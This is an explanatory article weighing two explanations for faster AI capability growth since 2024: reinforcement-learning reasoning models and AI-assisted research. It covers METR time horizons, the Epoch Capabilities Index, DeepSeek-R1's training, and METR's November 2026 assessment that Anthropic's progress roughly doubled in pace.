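# Reasoning models or AI-assisted research: what made AI progress faster after 2024

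## The speed-up since 2024 and the causes proposed for it

Several measures of what artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do have risen faster since 2024 than in the years before. The two most discussed are the "time horizon" and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and on both the best models began to improve more quickly during 2024. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California that tests AI models, tracks the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Epoch AI, a research organisation that gathers data on AI, calculates the ECI by combining results from many tests into a single score for each model.

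Researchers offer two explanations for the speed-up. The first is that around 2024, companies such as OpenAI began to train models by trial and error on tasks whose answers a program can check, and let the models use more computation to think before answering. This change may speed up progress for a few years and then bring little further improvement. The second is that AI now does part of the work of AI research, so each generation of models helps people build the next one sooner. Both explanations may be right, for different years.

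### What a time horizon measures

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the time horizon because ordinary benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, quickly become too easy and cannot be used to compare models of very different strength. They assembled 170 tasks that a program can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking the shell script out of four file names, take a person a few seconds. A 56-minute task in the middle of the range is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, inferring the conversion rules from examples. One eight-hour task is to speed up a tool that simulates trades by rewriting parts of it for a graphics processor.

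To determine how long each task takes a human, METR pays professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience to do it from the same instructions the AI gets. It then takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. If nobody tried the task or finished it, a researcher estimates the time.

The AI model then makes several attempts at every task, inside software that lets it run commands and read the results. Each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. For each model METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time for the task:

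$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *t* is the human time, *h* is the time horizon, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the fraction is one half for any *β*, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. If *h* is 60 minutes and *β* is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. The same curve gives an 80% horizon, which Kwa and colleagues found to be roughly five times shorter than the 50% one.

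A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, not to how long a model can work alone. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete successfully, according to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A model with a two-hour horizon also does not have an even chance on every two-hour task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded on every attempt for about a third of the tasks, failed on every attempt for another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

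The humans in the comparison are also new to each task, more like a freelancer on the first day than an employee who knows the code. When Kwa and colleagues looked at fixes to METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintain it. So the length of a horizon depends heavily on whose time METR counts. The growth rate is less affected, because an error that multiplies every model's horizon by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time.

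### How fast horizons have grown

Kwa and colleagues found that the best horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 (207 days in their fit, 95% confidence interval 166 to 240). They added that growth might have accelerated in 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) repeated the exercise with 228 tasks, a version it calls Time Horizon 1.1, and fitted the trend over three periods. The last column below shows the factor by which the horizon grows in a year, which is 2 to the power 365/*d* for a doubling time of *d* days.

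| Fit | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, models since 2019 | 207 days | about 3.4 times |
| METR, January 2026, models since 2019 | 196.5 days | about 3.6 times |
| METR, January 2026, models since 2023 | 130.8 days | about 7 times |
| METR, January 2026, models since 2024 | 88.6 days | about 17 times |

The 17-fold figure deserves the most caution, because METR published a confidence interval for the fit since 2023 (107 to 161 days) but none for the fit since 2024, and because the result depends on the choice of tasks. On the old set of 170 tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days, or about 10-fold growth a year. The new set lowered the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. On both sets, horizons have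 grown faster since 2024 than over the whole period.

The January figures also contain an error. METR's fitting procedure penalised steep curves, which made every model's curve a little too shallow and tended to raise the horizons of strong models and lower those of weak ones. When METR (2026) removed the penalty on 3 March, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%. The error exaggerated the trend only slightly, because a 20% drop in the newest value is about a third of one doubling, and the two years from the start of 2024 contain about eight doublings at an 89-day pace.

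More recent fits support this. METR's results page lists time horizons but no headline doubling time. Poleg, who charts METR's results file on the site *Old/New*, reports a fitted doubling time of about 188 days over all years and about 129 days since 2023, with the latest model dating from April 2026. The post-2023 estimate was 131 days in January, so the correction and several new models together hardly changed it.

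The top of the scale has become a problem. METR's set has no task longer than 30 hours, and when METR published the January table, it had timed people on only five of the set's 31 tasks of eight hours or more. In a February progress report, METR (2026) called the set "now nearly saturated", and since 8 May its results page has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

The estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was unreliable even below that line. METR put its horizon at about 12 hours, but the estimate dropped to 7 hours 11 minutes when METR left out publicly available tasks, mostly because the model had done very well on a handful of public machine-learning tasks. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, the estimate fell to 9 hours, even though this record was strictly better. Without the odd failures on easy tasks, the fitted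 curve could drop more steeply. For the strongest models of 2026, horizons are therefore a poor guide to whether progress is speeding up or slowing down.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI draws on more than one set of tasks and uses item response theory, the kind of statistics that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. The method estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together, so that a model's chance of a right answer depends on the gap between the two. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the version Epoch used for a companion index of mathematics tests, in which the chance of a right answer is σ(*a*(*θ* − *b*)). Here *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0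 and 1.

The units are arbitrary, and two scores set the scale: 130 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and 150 for GPT-5 (August 2025). In a table by Epoch AI, GPT-4 (March 2023) has 125.8, OpenAI's o1 (December 2024) has 142.3 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) has 154.0. Points can't be converted into hours of work, so the useful comparison is between rates. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards.

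The earlier rate of 8 points a year is less certain than the later rate of 15. Epoch warns that scores from before 2023 are highly uncertain, and even GPT-4's score has an interval of 114.6 to 132.7. Epoch also fitted METR's time horizons and found a milder acceleration of about 40%, beginning in October 2024.

### The terms of the dispute

Pre-training is the first stage in making a language model. The model processes a very large body of text and learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The result is a "base model", which has learned a great deal about language, facts and code. For years, developers usually improved models by making them larger and training them on more text, and the computation required grew steeply with each generation.

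Reasoning models go through a further stage of training, called reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards. Developers give the model problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions or coding tasks with tests, and adjust it to make the successful attempts more likely. Models trained this way write out a long chain of thought before they answer. People had been prompting earlier models to work step by step since about 2022, but OpenAI's o1, released as a preview in September 2024, was the first prominent model trained to do so.

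Inference-time compute is the computation used to run a finished model. It increases when a model writes a longer chain of thought, or makes several attempts at a problem and keeps the best. A reasoning model's ability depends partly on the compute used for each question, so the same model can perform at several levels depending on how long it may think. Epoch's table therefore lists models with their settings, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with an allowance of 64,000 tokens for thinking. In its April report, Epoch points out that heavier reinforcement learning, more inference-time compute and written-out reasoning all arrived within the same few months. The term "reasoning models" covers all three, and the dates alone cannot show which of them caused the speed-up.

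Research uplift is how many times faster research goes with AI tools than without them. It is smaller than the speed-up on the activities AI helps with most. If writing code fills half of a researcher's week and AI makes it eight times faster, the whole job goes about 1.8 times faster, because the other half takes as long as before. Counts of code are therefore weak evidence of uplift on their own. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), lead author of the time-horizon paper, argued that this implies coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output, provided that each line is as good and as concise as before 2025. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions. A company's progress also depends on the computing power available for experiments, so doubling each researcher's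 output need not double the pace at which models improve.

### Three readings of the speed-up

One proposed explanation for the speed-up is a one-time change of method, the move to training models to reason. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) models a system's ability as the product of two technologies, the base model and reasoning. It argues that gains from larger base models levelled off after 2023 because scaling had become too expensive, and that reasoning has kept growth going since. Training models to reason was a little over a year old when the paper appeared in February 2026, so large early gains are to be expected, and the paper suggests that they may start to plateau in the near future. Epoch also connects the acceleration with reasoning models, but does not forecast a plateau.

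The rival explanation is that AI's own contribution to research is the main cause. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), staff at leading companies now hand core research tasks to teams of AI systems, which they did not do even a year earlier. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) counts this contribution among the best evidence that progress will accelerate. It cites a roughly fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's researchers reported for themselves, but warns that they probably overstated it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the evidence mixed, partly because tests of research engineering leave out much of what slows real research, such as vague goals and the long wait to learn whether a new idea has improved a model.

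AI-assisted research probably came too late to explain the speed-up in 2024. GPT-4o, a leading model of May that year, had a time horizon of about six minutes on METR's current tasks. A tool like that saves a programmer some typing, but it is hard to see how it could have nearly doubled the pace of a whole field within months. A mixed explanation avoids this problem by attributing the break in 2024 to reasoning models and what has happened since late 2025 to AI-assisted research. METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November 2026, gives some support to the second part. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that METR estimated the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and attributed most of the gain to AI.

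The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If reasoning models caused the speed-up, progress should fall back towards its earlier rate unless another new method turns up, though models would keep the capabilities they had gained. Reinforcement learning began as a small share of the computation that goes into a model, so developers could increase it much faster than their total budgets. Once it takes up a large share, it can grow only as fast as the budget does. If AI-assisted research is the cause, the speed-up has no such natural end, because better models make research faster and faster research makes better models. Progress could then keep accelerating, depending on how much harder each further improvement is to find and whether computing power limits research. The *International AI Safety Report* describes the extreme case as one in which "decades of progress could happen in years".

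Even if the pace stays constant, the different rates give very different dates for a one-month horizon. Kwa and colleagues count a month of work as 167 hours, which is just under four doublings above the 12 hours that METR measured for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. A model would reach that horizon in the spring of 2028 at the old seven-month pace, in June 2027 at the pace since 2023, and in January 2027 at the pace since 2024. All three dates assume the 12-hour measurement is accurate, and METR would need much longer tasks than it has now to check any of them.

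## The case for reasoning models as the cause

A new training method could explain the speed-up only if it was powerful enough to change the trend across the whole field and companies could adopt it within months. Reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards has a good claim to meeting both conditions. OpenAI's o1 was the method's first prominent product, but DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, China, disclosed much more about how it trained its own reasoning model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the work, and Guo, Yang and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, in *Nature* in September 2025.

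### One round of training

DeepSeek built two reasoning models from a base model that had only been pre-trained, on 14.8 trillion tokens. The company trained R1-Zero with reinforcement learning alone, while R1, the version meant for users, also learned from examples of good answers. R1-Zero is more useful for judging reinforcement learning, because that was the only training added to the base model.

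In each training step, the model wrote 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, following a prompt to give its reasoning before its answer. The model generates text partly at random, so the 16 attempts differed, and on a moderately difficult question some were right and others wrong.

A program then scored every attempt. For a mathematics question, it compared the final answer with a reference answer, and for a programming question, it ran the code against a set of tests. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) defines this reward in the usual way, as 1 if the checker finds the answer equivalent to the reference and 0 otherwise. DeepSeek added a second reward for following the required layout, but none for the quality of the reasoning. DeepSeek's questions included 26,000 in mathematics, 22,000 multiple-choice questions in science and 8,000 real software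 bugs to fix. It left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check.

The next stage turns rewards into "advantages", which measure how much better or worse an attempt did than the model's other attempts at the same question. If *r* is an attempt's reward and the group has *G* attempts, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. Suppose the model makes 8 attempts and 3 are correct. The mean reward is 3/8, or 0.375, and the standard deviation is about 0.484. Each correct attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.484, about +1.29, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.375)/0.484, about −0.77. The advantages in a group always add up to zero. The table shows what happens when the same 8 attempts go better or worse.

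| Correct attempts out of 8 | Mean reward | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 3 | 0.375 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 7 | 0.875 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 or 1 | none | none |

A rare success on a hard question therefore has a large effect on training, while a question that the model always or never gets right has none. *Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning for reasoning, credits this comparison within the group with keeping the training signal reliable even when rewards are sparse. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation has the side effect of giving extra weight to questions on which nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail.

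Finally, the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. To keep a single step from changing the model too much, it caps the credit it gives for raising any attempt's probability and adds a small penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. The researchers replaced the reference copy with the current model every 400 steps. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts.

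Every word in a successful attempt gets the same credit, wrong turns included, because the program checks only how the attempt ended. To assign credit more precisely, an older algorithm trains a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict from a half-written answer how it will turn out. DeepSeek's researchers argue that such predictions are especially hard for long chains of thought, since the model writing them may later revise or contradict its early steps. Comparing whole attempts with one another avoids this problem and the computation a second model requires. Over millions of attempts, training still reinforces habits that tend to lead to right answers.

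R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. This somewhat overstates the method's effect, because a raw base model is poor at answering questions of any kind. DeepSeek-V3, the finished chat model built on the same base, scored 39.2%, about half of R1-Zero's final score. Leaked test questions could also inflate results, and the researchers admit that their filters would miss paraphrased questions. But R1-Zero scored 88.1% on a 2024 Chinese olympiad held after the base model's training data ended, against 43.2% for DeepSeek-V3.

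The researchers concluded that base models already have considerable latent reasoning ability, which hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computation will bring out. DeepSeek had trained its base model on a great deal of mathematics and code, including web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. The model could therefore already produce plausible solutions some of the time, which gave reinforcement learning something to select from. This helps explain how a fairly short stage of training could have so large an effect, and it also means that the gains depended on years of earlier pre-training.

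### Longer chains of thought

R1-Zero's answers grew steadily longer during training, into the thousands of tokens, although the reward did not depend on length. The researchers initially capped each attempt at 32,768 tokens. When they doubled the cap after about 8,200 steps, answer length and accuracy both jumped. In this experiment, the model improved partly because it could think for longer.

Earlier models benefited much less from extra thinking. People could prompt the original GPT-4 to reason step by step, but according to Epoch AI, the returns diminished sharply as the reasoning got longer. A model that makes an early mistake and never goes back to correct it gains little from reasoning for longer. Reinforcement learning changed that by rewarding whatever the model did in its longer attempts that led to a correct answer.

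Even so, accuracy tends to rise more slowly as a model writes more tokens. When researchers plot a reasoning model's accuracy against the number of tokens it writes, with tokens on a logarithmic scale, the points tend to fall on a straight line, so each doubling of the tokens adds about the same number of percentage points. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens helps about as much as going from 16,000 to 32,000, though the second step takes 16 times as many additional tokens.

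The curve might have this shape because the amount of thinking that questions need varies by orders of magnitude. Some take a few hundred tokens, others a few thousand, and others tens of thousands. If a test contains roughly equal numbers of questions at each of these scales, each doubling of the token allowance lets the model solve about the same number of additional questions. The line must eventually flatten because no model can score above 100%, and it will flatten below that if the model cannot solve some questions at any length.

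A developer can also use computation to run a model several times on the same question and take the most common answer. That raised R1-Zero's AIME score from 77.9% to 86.7%. One practical advantage of longer chains is that the model can adjust their length itself. R1 uses few tokens on easy questions and many on hard ones, although DeepSeek's researchers found that it still sometimes overthinks simple ones.

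### What the change was worth in computing power

Ten points on one test may be harder to gain than thirty on another, so raw scores can't show whether the change was big enough to alter a trend. Almost a year after o1 appeared, Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI instead estimated its value as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have had to increase the older model's pre-training compute to get the same improvement without reasoning training.

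Their method relies on the fact that models with more pre-training compute reliably score higher on benchmarks. They took a family of models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, and fitted an S-shaped curve *S* that relates pre-training compute to the score on one test. Then they read the curve backwards. For a reasoning model and the ordinary model it probably came from, the gain is

$$\text{gain} = \frac{S^{-1}(\text{score of the reasoning model})}{\text{pre-training compute of the ordinary model}}$$

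where *S*⁻¹ gives the compute that would produce a given score. On GPQA Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions at doctoral level, the estimate for o1 in its "high" setting was about 9. In other words, GPT-4o would have needed roughly nine times its pre-training compute to match o1. Ho and Berg repeated the exercise on two mathematics tests and with other pairs of models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The results for the Claude pair were broadly similar, lying between 1 and 100 with a central value of about 10. They think that is plausibly more than the gain from the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, at least on these tests.

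OpenAI and Anthropic probably got this gain with less than 20% more training compute. Epoch AI estimates that the total compute used to train leading models grows about fourfold a year, so a tenfold increase takes about 20 months. The range is wide, though, from a gain of 1, which is equal to no compute growth, to a gain of 100, which is equal to more than three years of it.

The estimate is uncertain for several reasons. OpenAI has not said which model o1 or o3 was based on, so the pairs are partly guesses. The family curves rest on few data points. Later models in a family also benefit from better pre-training methods, and the curve includes those gains in the effect of compute. This overstates the effect of compute, so the estimate may be too low. Where a test is nearly solved, the curve flattens, so a point or two of score corresponds to a large difference in compute. The figure of 10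 is best read as an order of magnitude.

The gain also varied with the test. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a large thinking allowance, it was four times as large on a mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. But the gain extended beyond mathematics. Across the benchmarks on which Epoch had results for both kinds of model, only about 10% showed essentially no improvement, and scores on most of the others rose by more than five percentage points. This breadth matters because the ECI combines many tests, so a gain on just one would barely move it.

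### Better answers or longer ones

Epoch's estimate combines two changes. Reinforcement learning made the models better, and the models also began to write much more for each question. Ho and Berg tried to separate the two using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can run with or without "extended thinking". They attributed the improvement from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking to training, and the further improvement from turning it on to thinking for longer. The two effects were roughly equal, which for a tenfold gain means about a threefold gain from each, since the gains multiply.

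In October 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord argued, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, that Ho and Berg attributed too much of the improvement to training. Even with extended thinking switched off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote answers about twice as long as its predecessor's, so some of the improvement they attributed to training came from longer answers.

Ord used the same Epoch data but compared the models at equal output length. He plotted Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores against the number of tokens it wrote under its various settings, drew a line through them, and measured how far below the line Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell. That gap is the gain from training at a fixed length. The rest of the improvement comes from writing longer chains of reasoning. On the hardest level of MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, the longest chains were up to 30 times as long.

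| Test | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer chains | Share from longer chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On MATH, 28 points over a 30-fold increase in length is a little under six points for each doubling.

Ord raises some of the weaknesses himself. Accuracy cannot fall below 0% or rise above 100%, so a straight line cannot hold everywhere, and on the mock AIME the data came close enough to one of those limits for this to matter. He tried S-shaped curves instead and found that the gain at equal length was still much the smaller of the two gains. He also had to extend the line beyond the data. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet's shortest answers were longer than its predecessor's, so the gain at equal length depends on an estimate of how the newer model would have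 done with shorter answers.

The whole analysis also relies on one pair of models from one company, and assumes that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the starting point for 3.7. Ord replies that any other improvements in 3.7's base model would only inflate the apparent gain from training. The figures also don't show what a second or third generation of reasoning training adds. It could raise the whole line, but only the companies have the data to check that.

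A more basic objection to reading the table as a division of credit is that Claude 3.5 Sonnet could not have gained 28 points by writing 30 times as much. Ord agrees that reinforcement learning taught the newer model to use such long chains productively, so without that training most of the gain in the second column would disappear too. The split is useful for comparing costs, because a company pays for training once but pays for a chain 30 times as long each time someone uses the model.

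Whether the gains came from longer outputs or from better performance at the same length matters less for explaining the speed-up, because both arrived with reasoning models. The measures of progress also leave out the cost of running the model. METR's time horizon depends on how long a task takes a person, however much the model spends on it. If a model succeeds only because it now writes 30 times as much, its horizon rises as much as if it had improved at the old length.

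### Why agents' tasks should get longer

Mathematics tests are quite different from METR's tasks, in which an agent may spend hours running commands, reading the results and changing files. On long tasks the main difficulty is often accumulated errors. If an agent has a 1% chance at each step of making a mistake that it never repairs, it has a 50% chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps, since 0.99 to the power 69 is about one half. If it learns to catch and fix half of those mistakes, it has the same chance of finishing a task of about 138 steps, and if it catches and fixes four out of five, about 346 steps. This is only an illustration, since real steps differ in difficulty and real errors come in clusters, but it shows how a modest improvement in reliability can produce a large increase in horizon.

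Reinforcement learning seems to encourage this kind of repair. DeepSeek's researchers counted words such as "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check" in R1-Zero's output and found that they became five to seven times as frequent during training. "Wait" was almost absent early on, then appeared in bursts after about 8,000 steps. The word counts would mean little on their own, since a model can write "wait" without having detected an error, but accuracy rose as well.

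The same training extends to tools. R1 could not use a search engine or a calculator, but Guo and colleagues expected the next version to do so, because training tasks that involve tools are not hard to set up. Later researchers used the same algorithm to train models with tools. In *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), for example, the model calls tools while it works on mathematics problems, a rule-based program checks the result, and the advantage formula is the one given above. For a coding agent, an attempt is a whole session of commands and edits, and the checker runs the project's tests at the end. An agent that tests its own work before it finishes will pass more often, so training reinforces the habit.

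METR's tasks also suit the method, because a program scores each one. DeepSeek's bug-fixing exercises are similar, each consisting of a problem description, faulty code and tests that the repaired version must pass. In its essay on reasoning models, Epoch AI expected the method to work best where the pre-training text contains plenty of relevant material and a program can easily check the solution. Programming meets both conditions better than almost any other paid work. So if this training caused the speed-up, time horizons should be among the measures that show it most.

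The early results for software are the weak point in this case. R1 reached a rating of 2,029 on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, compared with 1,134 for DeepSeek-V3. But on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software projects, it scored only 49.2%, compared with V3's 42.0%. Similarly, the full version of o1 scored 79.2% on the AIME to GPT-4o's 9.3%, but only 48.9% to 38.8% on SWE-bench Verified. DeepSeek attributes R1's small gain to having done little reinforcement learning on software tasks, because their tests take a long time to run and slow down training.

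This suggests that skill at short puzzles only partly carries over to long tasks, and that companies had to train on long tasks directly. Epoch's essay also predicted that reliable computer-using agents would arrive significantly later than good reasoning models. If so, agents' horizons should have begun to grow faster some time after the first reasoning models, as developers built suitable tasks and checkers. DeepSeek published no measure of task length for R1, so the link between its results and longer horizons is inferred from the mechanism, though the inference is reasonable.

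### What it cost at first

Ege Erdil estimated in Epoch's newsletter that R1's reinforcement-learning stage cost about $1 million. DeepSeek's own figures, published with the *Nature* version, are lower. At a rental price of $2 an hour for each Nvidia H800 chip, they total $294,000, made up of $202,000 for training R1-Zero, $10,000 for creating example answers, and $82,000 for training R1 itself. Training R1-Zero took 512 chips a little over eight days.

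These figures leave out the salaries of a large team, preliminary experiments run on other chips with a smaller model, and the base model. Epoch AI calculated that pre-training the base model took about 2.66 million chip-hours, or $5.3 million at the same price. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* puts the cost at about $6 million. The additional training that produced a reasoning model therefore cost around 5% as much as pre-training on DeepSeek's figures, or nearly 20% on Erdil's. It probably took an even smaller percentage of the computation used in pre-training, because Epoch AI assumes that each chip does less computation per hour during reinforcement learning.

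The price was low partly because nobody had to grade the attempts. Earlier methods of improving a finished model relied on people to write example answers or compare responses. For R1-Zero, the expensive human contribution was a set of questions with known answers, and the rest of the cost was computer time.

This small start left a lot of room for growth. On DeepSeek's figures, a company could have multiplied its spending on this stage by 18 before it matched the cost of pre-training. Ord argues more generally that developers could scale up reinforcement learning 10-fold or even 100-fold before they doubled the total compute used in training. According to Epoch AI, compute for reasoning training grew from o1 to o3 at a rate of about tenfold every few months, much faster than the fourfold yearly growth in overall training compute.

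The low cost also helped the method spread. DeepSeek released R1's parameters for anyone to download, and by September 2025 people had downloaded them 10.9 million times from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Reasoning ability was also easy to pass on to other models. DeepSeek trained six smaller models, with between 1.5 billion and 70 billion parameters, on about 800,000 example answers, most of them reasoning that earlier versions of R1 had produced. The smaller models did better than the ones they were built from. Developers can also use such examples to improve models that do not produce long chains of thought. Epoch AI suspected that xAI had done this with the ordinary version of Grok 3, which was surprisingly good at the AIME. Comparing reasoning models with ordinary ones may therefore understate what the method contributed.

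### The argument for a change of method

Those who credit reasoning models begin their argument with pre-training. According to Ord, the growth of pre-training compute, which had driven progress for years, stalled, and since late 2024 developers have instead scaled up the compute used for reinforcement learning and for each answer. They had barely used either kind of scaling before, so a small addition to their budgets gave them the equivalent of perhaps 20 months' growth in training compute. The gains came on the kinds of tasks that METR and Epoch measure.

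A single gain of that size would lift a trend line once without making it steeper. The measures show faster growth over a couple of years, so the explanation works only if the gains kept coming. Supporters point to the tenfold increases in reinforcement learning, each of which also let models make good use of longer chains of thought. But reinforcement learning could not keep growing faster than total budgets for long, and in 2025 Epoch thought reasoning training might catch up with total budgets within about a year.

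At least one supporter of the theory, Erdil, predicted that progress would accelerate in 2025, partly because so little money had gone into this stage of training and each increase had improved the results so much. Progress was fast in 2025, but the faster period had begun in 2024. The preview of o1 came out a month before the break that Epoch found in time horizons, but five months after the one it found in the ECI. That second gap is a problem for the theory, unless Epoch's date is off or the first gains came from something else.

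This account doesn't require AI to have helped with the research. At DeepSeek, people devised the algorithm, collected the questions and ran the experiments, but they used language models for some of the work of making R1. To get reliable tests for about 7,700 contest problems, the researchers had an earlier model, DeepSeek-V2.5, write programs that generated candidate test cases, then used known correct and incorrect solutions to remove the bad ones. They also used DeepSeek-V3 to judge answers and to rewrite R1-Zero's reasoning in a more readable form.

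## The case for AI speeding up its own development

The language models that helped DeepSeek make R1 did only supporting jobs. The leading companies say that by 2026, AI systems were writing most of the companies' code and doing part of their research.

The strongest evidence that this help has made models improve faster is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Most earlier estimates came from the companies or from outsiders who could study only released models, but METR examined Anthropic from the inside. It concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the difference.

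### How METR studied Anthropic

The project ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff. They set out to learn whether Anthropic's progress had sped up, how much of any speed-up came from AI, and whether anything was likely to stop it from going further.

Anthropic gave the team benchmark scores for unreleased models, along with sample tasks and the amounts its agents had spent on them. The team also saw how much computation went into each part of training and how efficiently the company had used computation in the past. It saw how many people worked at the company, how much code they produced and what they spent on running AI agents. It read internal surveys on how much AI helped each of Anthropic's teams and interviewed about 15 key employees. The interviews excluded the most sensitive topics, and Anthropic declined to provide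 information in a few cases.

METR also worked closely with two Anthropic researchers who, it believes, know the most at the company about measuring this kind of acceleration. They collected data, ran analyses and commented on METR's work. Outsiders could hardly have made sense of so much internal material in eleven weeks without their help, but their involvement also meant that the company under study supplied both the data and some of the analysis.

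METR is funded by donations and took no payment from Anthropic, but it did use the company's models for free, mostly to analyse data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that one team member had discussed a job at Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. It also reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check halfway through, before METR had reached a conclusion. The check was of how the company divides its computing power between improving models and making them safe. Dropping it doesn't affect the estimate of the pace, but it shows that Anthropic kept control over what the team could examine.

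Anthropic also had the right to remove any non-public information from the published report, and it used that right extensively.

### How much faster Anthropic's models improved

METR's main published measure is the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which also covers the company's unreleased models. METR found that the score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

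If Anthropic's score had been rising by 10 points a year before October 2025, to take an illustrative figure, it would have risen by about 19 points in the year since, with an interval of 15 to 28 points. That would be almost as much progress as in the previous two years combined. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic appears to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025.

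The confidence interval reflects uncertainty in the ratio under only one method of analysis. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's alternative choices of method gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. At 1.1 there would be almost no acceleration, and at 2.9 Anthropic would have made nearly three years of progress in one. Most of the range is well above 1, so some acceleration looks likely, but its size depends a good deal on judgement.

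The newest models, which the public cannot use, have a large effect on the result. The Indian Express identifies three, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4. Anthropic finished training the first in July 2026, the second in August or September, and the third in September or October. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed the assessment on his Substack, thezvi, thinks these models rule out the view that Claude Mythos was a single jump and the pace was otherwise unchanged, which someone could still argue from the released models alone. With the internal models included, the estimate rose to 1.9 from the roughly 1.7 that Anthropic had given in the documentation for a recent Haiku model.

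This is a good reason to trust METR's inside view over public data. It also means that much of the argument depends on three models from the last few months of the series. Bot Mutiny adds that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, and when a model gets nearly everything right, a few questions can change its estimated ability a lot.

In a second comparison, METR included models from all developers instead of Anthropic's alone, and the ratio fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible reasons for the gap. Anthropic's earlier figures may understate how good its models were, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was. In that case 1.4 may be nearer the truth. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does, and then Anthropic's own series would be the better guide to real ability. The published evidence doesn't settle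 which is right. The difference matters because chance variation or a change of method could more easily produce a 40% speed-up than a 90% one.

METR based its overall estimate of "around twice" on the AECI and other evidence, including material that Anthropic removed. The team would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. Most of the staff who worked on the project accept the estimate, though they disagreed among themselves and remain very uncertain.

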